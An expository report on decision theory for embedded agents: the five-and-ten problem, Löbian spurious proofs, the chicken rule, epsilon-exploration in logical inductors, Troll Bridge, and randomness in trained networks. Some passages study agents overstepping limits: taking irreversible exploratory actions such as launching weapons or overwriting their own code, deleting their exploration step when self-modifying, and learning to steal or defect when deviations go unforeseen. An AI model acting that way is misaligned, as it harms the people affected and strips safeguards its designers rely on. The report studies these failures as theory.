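# Whether randomness in trained agents supplies the counterfactuals that idealized agents lack

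## The five-and-ten problem and the two repairs that keep every action open

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses among actions by comparing how each would turn out. It has to consider every available action, although it will take only one. In philosophy, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. An *action counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if an agent took a given action, including one it will not take. People make such claims often and without difficulty, and a chess program relies on them whenever it rejects a move.

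If an agent can work out in advance which of two actions it will take, any question about what would happen if it took the other starts from a premise it knows to be false, and standard methods of reasoning then give a wrong answer or no answer. A wrong answer can last, because an agent that mistakenly avoids an action never sees the result that would correct it. Theorists have proposed two repairs for idealized agents. The *chicken rule* makes the agent take any action that it proves it will not take, and *epsilon-exploration* makes it take every action with some small probability.

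AI systems that learn from data also have randomness. Developers add noise during training, and a language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution instead of always choosing the most likely one. That randomness might do for trained agents what the repairs do for idealized ones, or it might only look similar. More capable systems might also lose any protection they have as their behaviour becomes nearly deterministic. Assessing these possibilities requires knowing exactly what goes wrong in the idealized case and what each repair supplies.

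### An agent that is part of its environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with a person playing a video game. To the player, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and the player can ask what any input would produce. Textbook decision theory likewise looks for the action *a* that maximizes some function *f*(*a*), which assumes that someone has already separated the agent from the world and written the world as a function of what the agent does. An embedded agent, such as a robot that reasons about the room it stands in and about its own circuits, has no such function to start from, because its choice is itself a fact about the room and only one choice fits the facts.

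Their main illustration is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and nothing matters except the money. The agent A and its universe U are two short programs, each with access to the source code of both. In slightly simplified form:

```
A():  search, up to a time limit, for a proof of
          (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
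      if some proof has x > y, output 5
      otherwise, output 10

U():  output whatever A() outputs
```

The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to more money than taking the $10 bill. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough search time, it always finds a proof and takes the $5, although someone glancing at the code would expect the search to fail.

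### How the agent proves its way to the $5

The result depends on two pieces of logic. One is the arrow in the program, which is the ordinary conditional of formal logic: "if *p* then *q*" counts as true whenever *p* is false, whatever *q* happens to be. The other is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. With □X short for "X is provable", it reads:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a theory can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then the theory can prove P. It can therefore prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that it already proves, though one might expect it to do so for any sentence. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces an expository note by Patrick LaVictoire on why the theorem comes up so often in this field. His answer is that it captures the basic self-reference of an algorithm that counts its own output as part of the universe.

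Let P be the sentence "if A takes the 5, U pays 5, and if A takes the 10, U pays 0". The derivation follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. It has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. The premise of the second half is therefore false, which makes the second half true as well.
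5. So if P has a proof, P is true: □P → P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the two programs and elementary logic, so the theory can prove the conclusion of step 5: □(□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
8. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

None of the steps contains a mistake. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that statement is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Their broader term, *spurious counterfactual*, also covers agents that do not use proofs. It means a wrong conclusion about an untaken action that persists because the agent does not take the action. More thinking time does not help, because it is what allows the agent to find the proof.

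In the comments on the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's essay *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked why the same argument does not work in favour of the $10, and another commenter, Eigil Rischel, worked out the reason. The agent needs only to find a proof to take the 5, but it must fail to find one to take the 10. It cannot prove in advance that it will fail without also proving that its own theory is consistent, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot do.

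The lopsided default is specific to this program and could be removed. If the agent instead accepts any proof that ranks the two bills, and searches short proofs first, it takes the $10 because the honest proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can be short too. If someone rewrites the universe in an equivalent but more complicated form, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, since it bypasses the added complexity. Demski added in the comments that people who build theorem provers seldom consider whether search order could affect which theorems are true, and that somebody had once seriously proposed a design much like the one above.

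*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) located the weak point more exactly. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose choices other systems can predict or copy.) The paper's agent looks for a proof of one payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest payoff. The derivation must twice infer, from the existence of a proof, that the agent will find it before any rival proof about the same action. Both inferences require the agent to know a good deal about the order in which it searches, so on this account the danger comes from that specific kind of self-knowledge.

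### The same failure with probabilities

An agent that works with probabilities would normally rate the $10 bill by its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Then

P(U pays 10 | A takes 10) = P(U pays 10 and A takes 10) / P(A takes 10) = 0/0,

and the quantity has no value. As Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe, in a deterministic environment a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action that the agent will not in fact take. Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to escape, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a known program will output is a logical truth. The proof-based agent could derive anything about the untaken bill. The probabilistic agent can derive nothing, so the choice falls to whatever number a programmer has put in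 place of 0/0.

People seem immune to this problem. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would mean ("I'd have to be blind"), but this does no harm because the $5 is the worse option. The formal agent can hold an equally absurd idea about the $10. Demski and Garrabrant see the puzzle as a sign of a gap in the theory of what a decision is. They write that they are not imagining future AI systems programmed in formal logic, or real systems failing because they are bad at counterfactuals. But they also describe a second way for a spurious counterfactual to persist, which doesn't depend on formal logic. An agent that underestimates an action avoids it, and so never gets the feedback that would have raised its estimate. A system that learns from its own experience could get stuck this way, regardless of what it knows about its source code.

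### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out the first repair, and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) states it compactly. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given sentence has a proof in some fixed theory. The agent follows three steps.

1. If the theory proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff *u* such that the theory proves "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is *u*".
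3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. The rule is never triggered if the theory proves only truths. If the theory proved that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would take it, and the theory would have proved something false.

Slepnev first wrote that a firing would make the theory inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's correction. If the agent's search is an ordinary finite computation, consistency is enough to rule out a firing, because the theory could retrace the computation, prove that the agent takes the $10, and so contradict itself. Slepnev's version uses an oracle, whose answers the theory cannot always verify, so this version needs the stronger assumption that the theory proves nothing false.

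The rule eliminates the spurious proof, so the agent compares only the correct payoffs. The theory can prove from the universe program that taking the $10 bill pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the bill pays $0, it could prove that the agent does not take the bill, but the rule makes such a proof impossible. The derivation above fails at step 2, because an agent that had found P could prove that it leaves the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10.

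The rule thus keeps an action logically open through a threat that the agent never has to carry out. Because the agent never takes the action, the rule produces no observations. Garrabrant pointed out in the forum discussion that the rule also assumes a prover that draws every consequence of what it knows. A less thorough prover might miss "I take 5", prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and complete the Löbian loop that way. Benson-Tilsen shows that only this rule guarantees the best action for one class of simple agents, but still calls it unsatisfying because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge.

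### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

Real machines are never quite certain of their own behaviour, since an AI system might know its source code perfectly and still not know whether its hardware will run the code correctly. That small doubt would raise the probability of every action above zero, so 0/0 would never arise. Demski and Garrabrant report that people often propose this as the solution, and give two reasons why it often fails. The first is that the agent can still find the spurious proof despite its uncertainty. If it is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem, the whole problem can occur within that 95%.

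The second reason concerns what the doubt is about. Demski and Garrabrant cite MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) for a case in which an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left of two paths. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other bad consequences would follow. The agent therefore has a well-defined prediction of what would happen if it went right, and it predicts a terrible outcome.

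In an example with invented figures, the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, insanity subtracts 100, and a damaging ray strikes one time in a million. If the agent turns right only when damaged, the expected value given a right turn is 10 − 100 = −90, even though a right turn without damage would be worth 10. The agent compares −90 with 5 and goes left, so right turns continue to happen only when it is damaged. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case in which the agent takes the best action only when cosmic rays strike and, given that it takes that action, would pay a significant sum for a reset.

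The −90 is correct as evidence, since anyone who saw this agent turn right would have good reason to suspect a fault in its circuits. But the agent is wrong to use the figure to choose, because a sound agent would not damage itself by turning right to get the 10. So a probability above zero lets the agent calculate a value for an action, but doesn't guarantee that the value describes the choice it faces.

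### Epsilon-exploration

The second repair, epsilon-exploration, forces the agent to actually take each action with some small probability ε, whatever its current estimates are. This removes the division by zero, as mere uncertainty does, but also gives the agent results to learn from. In the same forum discussion, a commenter proposed solving the five-and-ten problem with an inconsequential grain of uncertainty, which would give the agent a tiny probability of choosing each bill. Garrabrant replied that this was a grain of exploration, because the agent would sometimes take the $10, and that uncertainty without exploration would make things worse, because nothing would justify the uncertainty.

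Suppose an agent faces the two bills repeatedly, with ε at 1%. It starts with the false estimate that the $10 bill pays $0, and gives that estimate the weight of one observation. The first forced choice of the $10 raises the average to $5, level with the other bill. The second raises it to about $6.67, and from then on the agent prefers the $10. Two forced choices take 200 rounds on average. After that, exploration costs an average of five cents a round, because one round in a hundred still goes to the $5 bill. The chicken rule has no such cost, and it works in a decision that the agent faces only once. Epsilon-exploration needs many similar decisions, and the agent's hypotheses must include something close to the truth.

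Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. They suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of the one it will take. This rule closely resembles the chicken rule, but it responds to near-certainty instead of proof and, unlike the chicken rule, can be triggered.

### Four tests for randomness

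These arguments imply four tests that any source of randomness should pass to yield sound action counterfactuals. The list is this report's summary, and none of the authors above gives it.

*Support* means that the agent takes each action often enough to matter. Taking it occasionally is not enough, because deliberate randomness has to produce the action more often than the accidents that would otherwise be its only cause. In the cosmic-ray case, if the agent on the two paths has a forced 1% chance of going right, damage causes only about one right turn in ten thousand, and the estimate for the right path rises from −90 to 9.99. If the forced chance is one in a hundred million, damage still causes 99% of right turns, and the estimate stays near −89.

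*Unpredictability* means that the agent cannot tell when it will deviate. If the agent with the two bills could recognize its exploratory rounds, it could record that the $10 bill pays $10 in those rounds and keep its old estimate of $0 for ordinary ones. No observation would contradict that estimate, since the agent takes the $10 only in exploratory rounds. The requirement is stricter in the proof-based setting, because an agent that can prove it is not about to explore faces the original problem again.

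*Feedback* means that the outcome of an action changes the agent's later estimates. Exploration may be the only source of data about some actions, but an agent that takes the $10 by chance a thousand times without revising its estimates will go on preferring the $5. The chicken rule supplies no feedback. Some actions also make feedback impossible. Garrabrant notes that an agent without a reset button will sometimes take an irreversible action while exploring, such as shutting itself off.

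*Representativeness* means that a random deviation has the same consequences as a deliberate choice. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail with the example of someone applying to be a security guard in a world where everyone explores at random. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. But the interviewer may not predict a theft that is a rare random deviation, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The applicant therefore learns from experience that stealing pays, even though an applicant who steals routinely would not get the job.

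The failure is easy to calculate in another of Garrabrant's examples. An agent plays matching pennies and wins if its coin shows the same face as its opponent's. The opponent knows the probability that the agent will play heads, but not the result of any single draw. It plays heads if that probability is below one half and tails otherwise. An agent that plays heads 1% of the time finds that heads wins every time. If it therefore switches to playing heads 99% of the time, the opponent switches to tails, and the agent still loses 99% of rounds.

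## What proofs about idealized agents show forced exploration can and cannot do

Mathematicians can often estimate how likely a statement is to be true long before anyone proves it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The statements include ones about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm works like a betting market. Simulated traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true, and the price of a contract is the statement's probability. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that computes its bets efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

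The agents that acted on the spurious proof reasoned by logic alone. An agent that relies on a logical inductor is closer to a learning agent, because the inductor's traders lose money and influence over the odds when they predict badly. One might expect such an agent to learn what the $10 bill is worth.

### A bet that never comes due

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that it may not. The agent faces the two bills over and over. On round *n* it consults the market as it stands after *n* steps, and compares the payoff it expects given each action:

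```
A_n = 5    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10   otherwise

U_n = A_n / 10
```

The $5 bill is therefore worth 0.5 and the $10 bill is worth 1. But with at least one logical inductor, this agent still converges on taking the $5 bill.

The construction gives a single trader most of the money in the market at the start. The trader spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are void unless a stated condition holds. Its bets push the market's expected payoff to about 0.5 for taking the 5 and about 0 for taking the 10, and no other trader has the funds to move these prices back. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 turn out to be accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in every later round.

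SamEisenstat explained in a comment on Garrabrant's post that traders can build conditional contracts out of ordinary ones. To bet at a price *q* that the payoff will be 1 given that the agent takes the 10, a trader buys one contract on "the agent takes the 10 and the payoff is 1" and sells *q* contracts on "the agent takes the 10". If the agent takes the 5, both statements are false and none of the contracts pays out. If the agent takes the 10 and receives 1, the trader gains 1 − *q*. The wealthy trader holds the opposite side of this bet at a price near 0, so it would owe almost 1 on each contract if the agent ever took the 10.

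The argument assumes that the market learns each round's action and payoff before the next round begins. If it learns them later, the trader can use the same strategy on rounds that are far enough apart.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether one very rich trader represents the difficulty. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so theorists tend to study worst cases like this one. Eisenstat expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. The construction proves that an agent can predict as well as the definition of a logical inductor requires and still settle on the worse bill. It doesn't show how often that would happen with an inductor that nobody had rigged.

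### Why the action has to happen

Epsilon-exploration adds two lines to the top of the agent's program:

```
A_n = 5    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε
      10   if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε
      5    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10   otherwise
```

If the market's probability that the agent takes the 10 is below ε, the agent takes the 10. The program is deterministic, so someone with enough computing power could work out every choice in advance, but the market cannot. If its price for "the agent takes the 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take the 10 every time, and any trader who noticed could profit by bidding the price up. The agent therefore takes the 10 on scattered rounds that the market cannot predict, which is why Garrabrant speaks of pseudorandomness.

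On each of those rounds the wealthy trader has to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that it starts with 1,000 and must sell 20 contracts a round to hold the expected payoff of the 10 near zero. It loses about 20 every time the agent takes the 10, so about 50 of these rounds ruin it. At an exploration rate of 1%, that takes around 5,000 rounds. The money goes to traders who rated the 10 correctly, and the agent then prefers the 10. Garrabrant states the result as convergence to the 10 on all but a proportion ε of rounds. The exact guarantee is a little weaker. It bounds the lower density of 5s, which means that their running share keeps returning to about ε or less but might rise in between.

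William_S proposed adding new traders at the start of each decision, with enough money to keep the market's probability of every action at ε or above, without forcing the agent to act on those probabilities. Eisenstat replied that this would not take any money from the wealthy trader. Its bets are void unless the agent takes the 10, so it can lose money only if the agent sometimes does so, whatever probability the market gives that action.

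The same reply bears on a wider dispute over whether exploration is a hack. In one online exchange, a participant argued that it is, because good decisions should not need occasional random actions. A sound theory, on this view, would rely only on the natural uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking and could still find a good argument for any option. Someone else asked why nearly all algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem (repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts) then explore options that look worse. The answer was that a bandit problem has many rounds, so early pulls provide information for later ones, whereas exploration in a one-shot decision serves only to make the counterfactuals well defined. Another participant agreed that exploration was a hack but was content to rely on it for now.

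For agents built on logical inductors, Eisenstat's objection also applies to natural uncertainty. If an agent is undecided every time but always ends up taking the 5, all the bets about the 10 are void. Repeated and one-shot decisions are also less distinct than the exchange suggests. A commenter under the forum post *Musings on Exploration* (2018) pointed out that a logical-inductor agent learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 facing the same two bills and see what results from the smaller agent's choice. An agent can therefore have data about a decision it meets only once, provided that some other agent took the unlikely action.

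### Where the chicken rule is the only guarantee

A sharper result holds for agents that can prove the payoff of each action and so don't need data. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent with a provability oracle. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one provable in its theory. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. In this universe, the payoff depends only on the action, and the true payoff of every action is provable in the agent's theory.

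For each action, the agent then stores either the true payoff or the first payoff it checks, so its behaviour depends only on those two numbers. The true payoff always has a proof. If the theory also proves a different payoff for the same action, the two proofs together imply that the agent does not take the action. Every payoff for that action then becomes provable, including the first one the agent checks.

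Suppose the agent checks $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If the theory proved that the agent leaves the $10, the agent would store 0 for that bill and 5 for the other, and so would leave the $10. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves that the agent leaves the $10, and the agent takes the $5. Now suppose that for every action the agent first checks an imaginary infinite payoff. A proof that it does not take some action would make it store infinity for that action and take it. This order of search therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, and the agent stores the true payoffs and takes the better bill.

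Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order always succeeds, except one that first checks the highest possible payoff for every action and so has the same effect. Under any other order, the agent can miss the action whose first-checked payoff is lowest. The Löbian argument prevents the agent from taking that action in some universe where a different action pays more than this lowest figure, even if the missed action would have paid very well. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success when the agent's designer does not know the payoffs in advance, so a different order can still succeed by luck.

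A comment by cousin_it under Garrabrant's post appears to contradict this. According to cousin_it, an agent with a halting oracle, or one described in modal logic (the logic of what is provable), does not need the chicken rule, so the trouble with the two bills comes from approximating such an agent. The two claims are compatible if cousin_it means only that no separate clause is necessary. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the search order alone is enough. *Musings on Exploration* likewise describes exploration in proof-based agents as implicit, because if the theory proved that the agent avoids an action, it could also prove arbitrarily good results for that action, and the agent would take it.

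Eisenstat agreed that a logical inductor that respects basic logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved would handle Garrabrant's two bills correctly. But Garrabrant chose the bills as an illustration. The inductor is meant for decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action leads to and has to generalize from experience, and Eisenstat thought those decisions would need new ideas. The chicken rule is also hard to transfer to agents that reason with probabilities. The most direct version takes any action as soon as its probability is 0. According to Benson-Tilsen, in one existing framework this might only raise the probability to something infinitesimal. Garrabrant's program avoids this problem by setting the threshold at a definite ε.

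### The explorer that learns the wrong action

An agent with an exploration clause can take an action either because it looks best or because the clause was triggered. Garrabrant considers this a larger problem than what the agent loses by exploring, because the action can have different consequences in the two cases. In particular, other parties can foresee one case and not the other.

To show the damage, Garrabrant keeps the exploring agent and changes the payoff to

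U_n = A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)^1000.

The agent now gets 5 or 10 for the bill it takes, plus a bonus of up to 100 if the market predicted that it would take the 5. Because of the high power, the bonus is large only if the prediction is almost certain. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller prize on the table. Here the predictor is no better at predicting than the agent, since both rely on the same market.

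With ε at one in 100,000, the payoffs come out roughly as follows.

| The agent's habit | Payoff on rounds when it takes the 5 | Payoff on rounds when it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the 5 | 104 | 109 |
| Almost always takes the 10 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 earns 104 a round. When it occasionally explores by taking the 10, it earns 109, because the market had not predicted the exploration and the bonus is still there. The agent learns that the 10 is worth 5 more, and switches. The market then learns to predict the 10, the bonus disappears, and the agent earns 10 a round. When it now explores by taking the 5, it earns only 5, so it keeps preferring the 10. The agent compares the two actions accurately throughout, but acting on those comparisons lowers its earnings by about 94 a round.

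More exploration would not help. At ε = 1%, the market's probability for the 5 can never exceed about 99%, so the exploration itself reduces the prize to at most about 100 × 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004.

Garrabrant's other case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate the agent. If the two start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and the agent treats the opponent's change of behaviour as unrelated to its own. The would-be security guard in Demski and Garrabrant's example is in the same position as the agents in both of Garrabrant's cases. If, for illustration, the wage is 10 a day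 and a theft is worth 5, the guard gets 15 on a day with an unforeseen theft and 10 on an honest day. An applicant who learns from this to steal ends up earning nothing.

The forum post *Predictable Exploration* (2017) argues that these failures all occur because epsilon-exploration reveals what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, whereas in these problems the agent needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. Exploring on a schedule that others can foresee could address this, but if the agent's own market can also predict the schedule, its estimates for the other actions again have no sound basis. The same problem arises if the agent receives a signal of whether it is about to explore. Ignoring the signal keeps the agent's estimates well defined but discards any other information the signal carries, while using it means conditioning on an event of probability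 zero again.

*Predictable Exploration* suggests a way between the two. An early stage of the market, which has run for only a short time, chooses a policy, and a later stage applies it. The early stage cannot predict the exploration, but other agents that have computed for longer can. The agent should also explore whole policies instead of single actions, because an agent that predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma invites defection. A better policy is to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the other player does, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate. The post concedes that a shrewd opponent could hold out for an even more generous policy. It also leaves open how early a stage one can trust, since a market that has run for less time is less intelligent.

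A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploratory rounds removes the difficulty in Garrabrant's Newcomblike problem, because exploring by taking the 5 then earns the bonus. Garrabrant also gives a variant in which exploration fails even with this predictor. Before each choice, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, but the predictor does not. On heads, the agent receives the bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 on tails. The best policy is to take the 10 on heads and the 5 on tails, which averages about 57.5, ignoring exploration. The agent instead takes the 10 on both heads and tails and averages 10. On heads, its action cannot change what it would have done on tails, and on tails it has no bonus to gain, so trying different actions in either situation does not reveal the value of the policy.

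### Troll Bridge

In the Newcomblike problems the environment doesn't detect exploration, but in *Troll Bridge* it does, and punishes it. An agent can stay on its side of a river for a payoff of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. A troll blows up the bridge, reducing the payoff to 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration step.

The evidence an agent collects confirms whichever opinion of the bridge it started with. If that opinion is low, the agent crosses only when it explores, so every crossing ends in an explosion, its estimate for crossing goes to 0, and it never chooses to cross. If the opinion is high, the agent crosses deliberately and collects 1 almost every time. With a 1% chance of a forced crossing, its crossings average about 0.99, well above the 0.5 for staying at home.

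The version for proof-based agents is harsher. There the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's theory of arithmetic is inconsistent, because an agent of this kind "explores" only if its theory has proved something false about it. The derivation resembles the one for the two bills:

1. Suppose the theory proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
2. The agent then expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so it crosses only if the theory is inconsistent and proves other things as well.
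3. If it does cross, then, the theory is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the supposed statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem it has a proof, and the agent stays.

No starting belief would get this agent to cross, although its theory is consistent and it could have crossed safely. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, considers this the real Troll Bridge and regards the version that punishes exploration in a learning agent as merely unfair. That version shows only that some learners never cross, because they start with a low estimate of crossing and the troll can detect exploration.

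*Musings on Exploration* also doesn't count the problem against exploration, because one can design a troll for almost any method of learning by trial. Some algorithms add a bonus to an option for the information it would yield, and a troll could strike whenever that bonus exceeds some threshold. A person might fail too if the troll struck whenever she thought she felt like doing something unusual to see what happens. The post at first exempted Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this also randomizes, and the author conceded that a troll could strike whenever crossing was not the agent's top-ranked action. The troll prevents a randomized trial, and people also depend on such trials to work out what causes what.

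That defence works for the learning agent but doesn't help the agent that decides by proof not to cross. For that agent, Demski suggests calculating counterfactual expectations separately from conditional ones, so that the two agree in every real situation but can differ inside a hypothetical argument. Then, even supposing the agent had a proof against crossing, it could still cross, and step 2 would fail. Demski wants the two expectations to agree in real situations because otherwise a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The proposal doesn't use forced exploration, but Demski had not yet constructed a theory that satisfies both conditions.

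### Rare actions and irreversible ones

Choosing ε is awkward even in an environment with no predictors or trolls. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem about the best estimates that an efficient computation can produce. To estimate the payoff of an action with probability *p*, such an estimator calculates how much payoff comes from occasions when the agent takes the action, then divides by *p*. The division multiplies any error in that amount by 1/*p*.

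If the first figure is off by 0.001, the error in the result is 0.002 for an action that the agent takes half the time, 0.1 at a probability of 1%, and 10 at one in ten thousand. Garrabrant's two bills are worth 0.5 and 1, so an error of 0.5 is enough to reverse their ranking, and the error reaches that size when the probability of the action falls to one in 500. An agent that averages the results it has seen has a milder version of the problem. Over *n* rounds it collects about *np* results, and the error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. In both cases the estimate gets steadily worse as the probability of the action approaches zero.

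This is a reason to keep ε large, but some actions cannot be undone, which is a reason to keep it small. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of taking such an action at each decision has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a million decisions. Letting exploration fade does not remove the danger if it fades slowly. An agent that explores each action with probability 1/*n* on round *n* explores each one only about 14 times on average in the first million rounds, but that average grows without limit as the rounds continue, and if the draws are independent, the agent is certain to try every action eventually.

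Demski makes the same point with a button that destroys the world. He proposes that an agent should explore only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh what it loses by exploring. *Musings on Exploration* recommends this too. Its model is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the best expected reward over time. AIXI experiments with an action if it believes that the action is not a trap and that the knowledge will later bring enough reward to make up for any lost by experimenting. The post adds that an agent can often learn about an action without taking it. For example, small nuclear tests in uninhabited places reveal much about what a full arsenal would do.

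However, exploring only for the value of information leaves the original problem partly unsolved, because an agent convinced that an action is disastrous sees no value in trying it. *Musings on Exploration* acknowledges this and cites Leike and Hutter's example of an AIXI agent whose initial beliefs give high probability to a world in which any departure from one fixed sequence of actions leads to hell. The agent follows the sequence forever, much as the agent with the rigged market takes the 5 forever. The post proposes that a young agent hand control to a human whenever it suspects a trap. A commenter thought the post still underrated traps, because an agent's initial beliefs can include simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then fail, so that no earlier evidence reveals them.

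### Whether an agent would keep its exploration step

Benson-Tilsen had already wondered whether an agent able to edit its own source code would delete the chicken rule. *Musings on Exploration* expects such an agent to delete its exploration clause as it matures, because the agent would see any exception to maximizing expected payoff as a defect and because exploration risks catastrophe. Under AIXI's current beliefs, its ordinary policy has a higher expected value than the same policy with exploration added.

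A commenter was unconvinced, arguing that if exploration is useful and the agent can recognize that, the agent has a reason to keep it. The argument is clearest for the chicken rule, because the rule has no downside and the agent may be unable to reason about alternative actions without it. The commenter also thought it somewhat plausible that an agent built on the chicken rule could learn to set it aside in special cases such as Troll Bridge.

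The two sides disagree about what information the agent uses to decide. An agent that wrongly believes the $10 bill is worthless and explores 1% of the time expects exploration to cost five cents a round, because once in a hundred rounds it gives up $5 for nothing. An agent that explores as often but values both bills correctly expects the same cost. If they use only their current estimates, both agents will delete the exploration step, including the one that still needs it. To keep it, an agent has to take into account that its estimates for actions it never takes may be wrong and that only exploration will correct them. AIXI allows for error by considering many environments, but it weights them by the same initial beliefs that can trap it.

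No proof establishes which way a capable agent would go. The commenter considered exploration and the chicken rule closely analogous given current understanding, but warned that the analogy may not last. Most of what theorists know about which features an agent would preserve when it rewrites itself comes from purely logical settings, where the results depend on Löb's theorem. An exploration step responds to probabilities, and the theorem does not hold if "provable" is replaced with "has a probability of at least 0.95".

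## Where randomness enters a trained agent and how much of it reaches each action

The agents in these proofs are short programs, and their exploration step is a line of code. A trained agent is usually a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers (its weights). In *reinforcement learning*, a training program lets the agent act, measures a reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions with good results become more likely. The trained agent's randomness comes from the surrounding software and the network's own probabilities, not from an exploration step written into the network. How this randomness affects untaken actions depends on how the agent represents them.

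### Three ways of representing an untaken action

A *value network* takes a situation and an action as input and returns an estimate of future reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that have a set of such estimates and a rule that picks an action by comparing them. When an agent makes a single choice between two bills, a common update replaces the estimate Q for the bill it took with (1 − α)Q + αr, where r is the money received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimates are entries in a table, the estimate for the other bill does not change. In a network, all estimates depend on the same weights, so the other estimate may change, but without any evidence about that bill.

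A *policy network* returns a probability for each action but doesn't estimate what any action leads to. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) gives the formula for how a training step changes the network's output. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers.) The change depends on the *advantage* A, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. If the agent took an action with probability π, the score behind that action's probability rises by ηA(1 − π), where η is the step size. Every other action's score falls by ηA times its own probability.

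Suppose a policy network takes the $5 bill 99% of the time and the $10 bill 1% of the time, and the baseline is its average reward of $5.05. Taking the $5 has an advantage of −0.05, so the update barely changes the policy. Taking the $10 has an advantage of 4.95, and with a learning rate of η = 0.1, a single such draw raises the probability of the $10 from 1% to about 2.6%. Until that draw happens, the network can keep taking the $5 for a long time without any belief about the $10, right or wrong.

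A *sequence model*, such as a large language model, predicts the next item in a sequence. When it serves as an agent, the sequence includes its own actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of agents that jointly predict their actions and observations in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and point out that current agents built on language models are predictors of this kind. Such an agent's own action can give it evidence about its surroundings.

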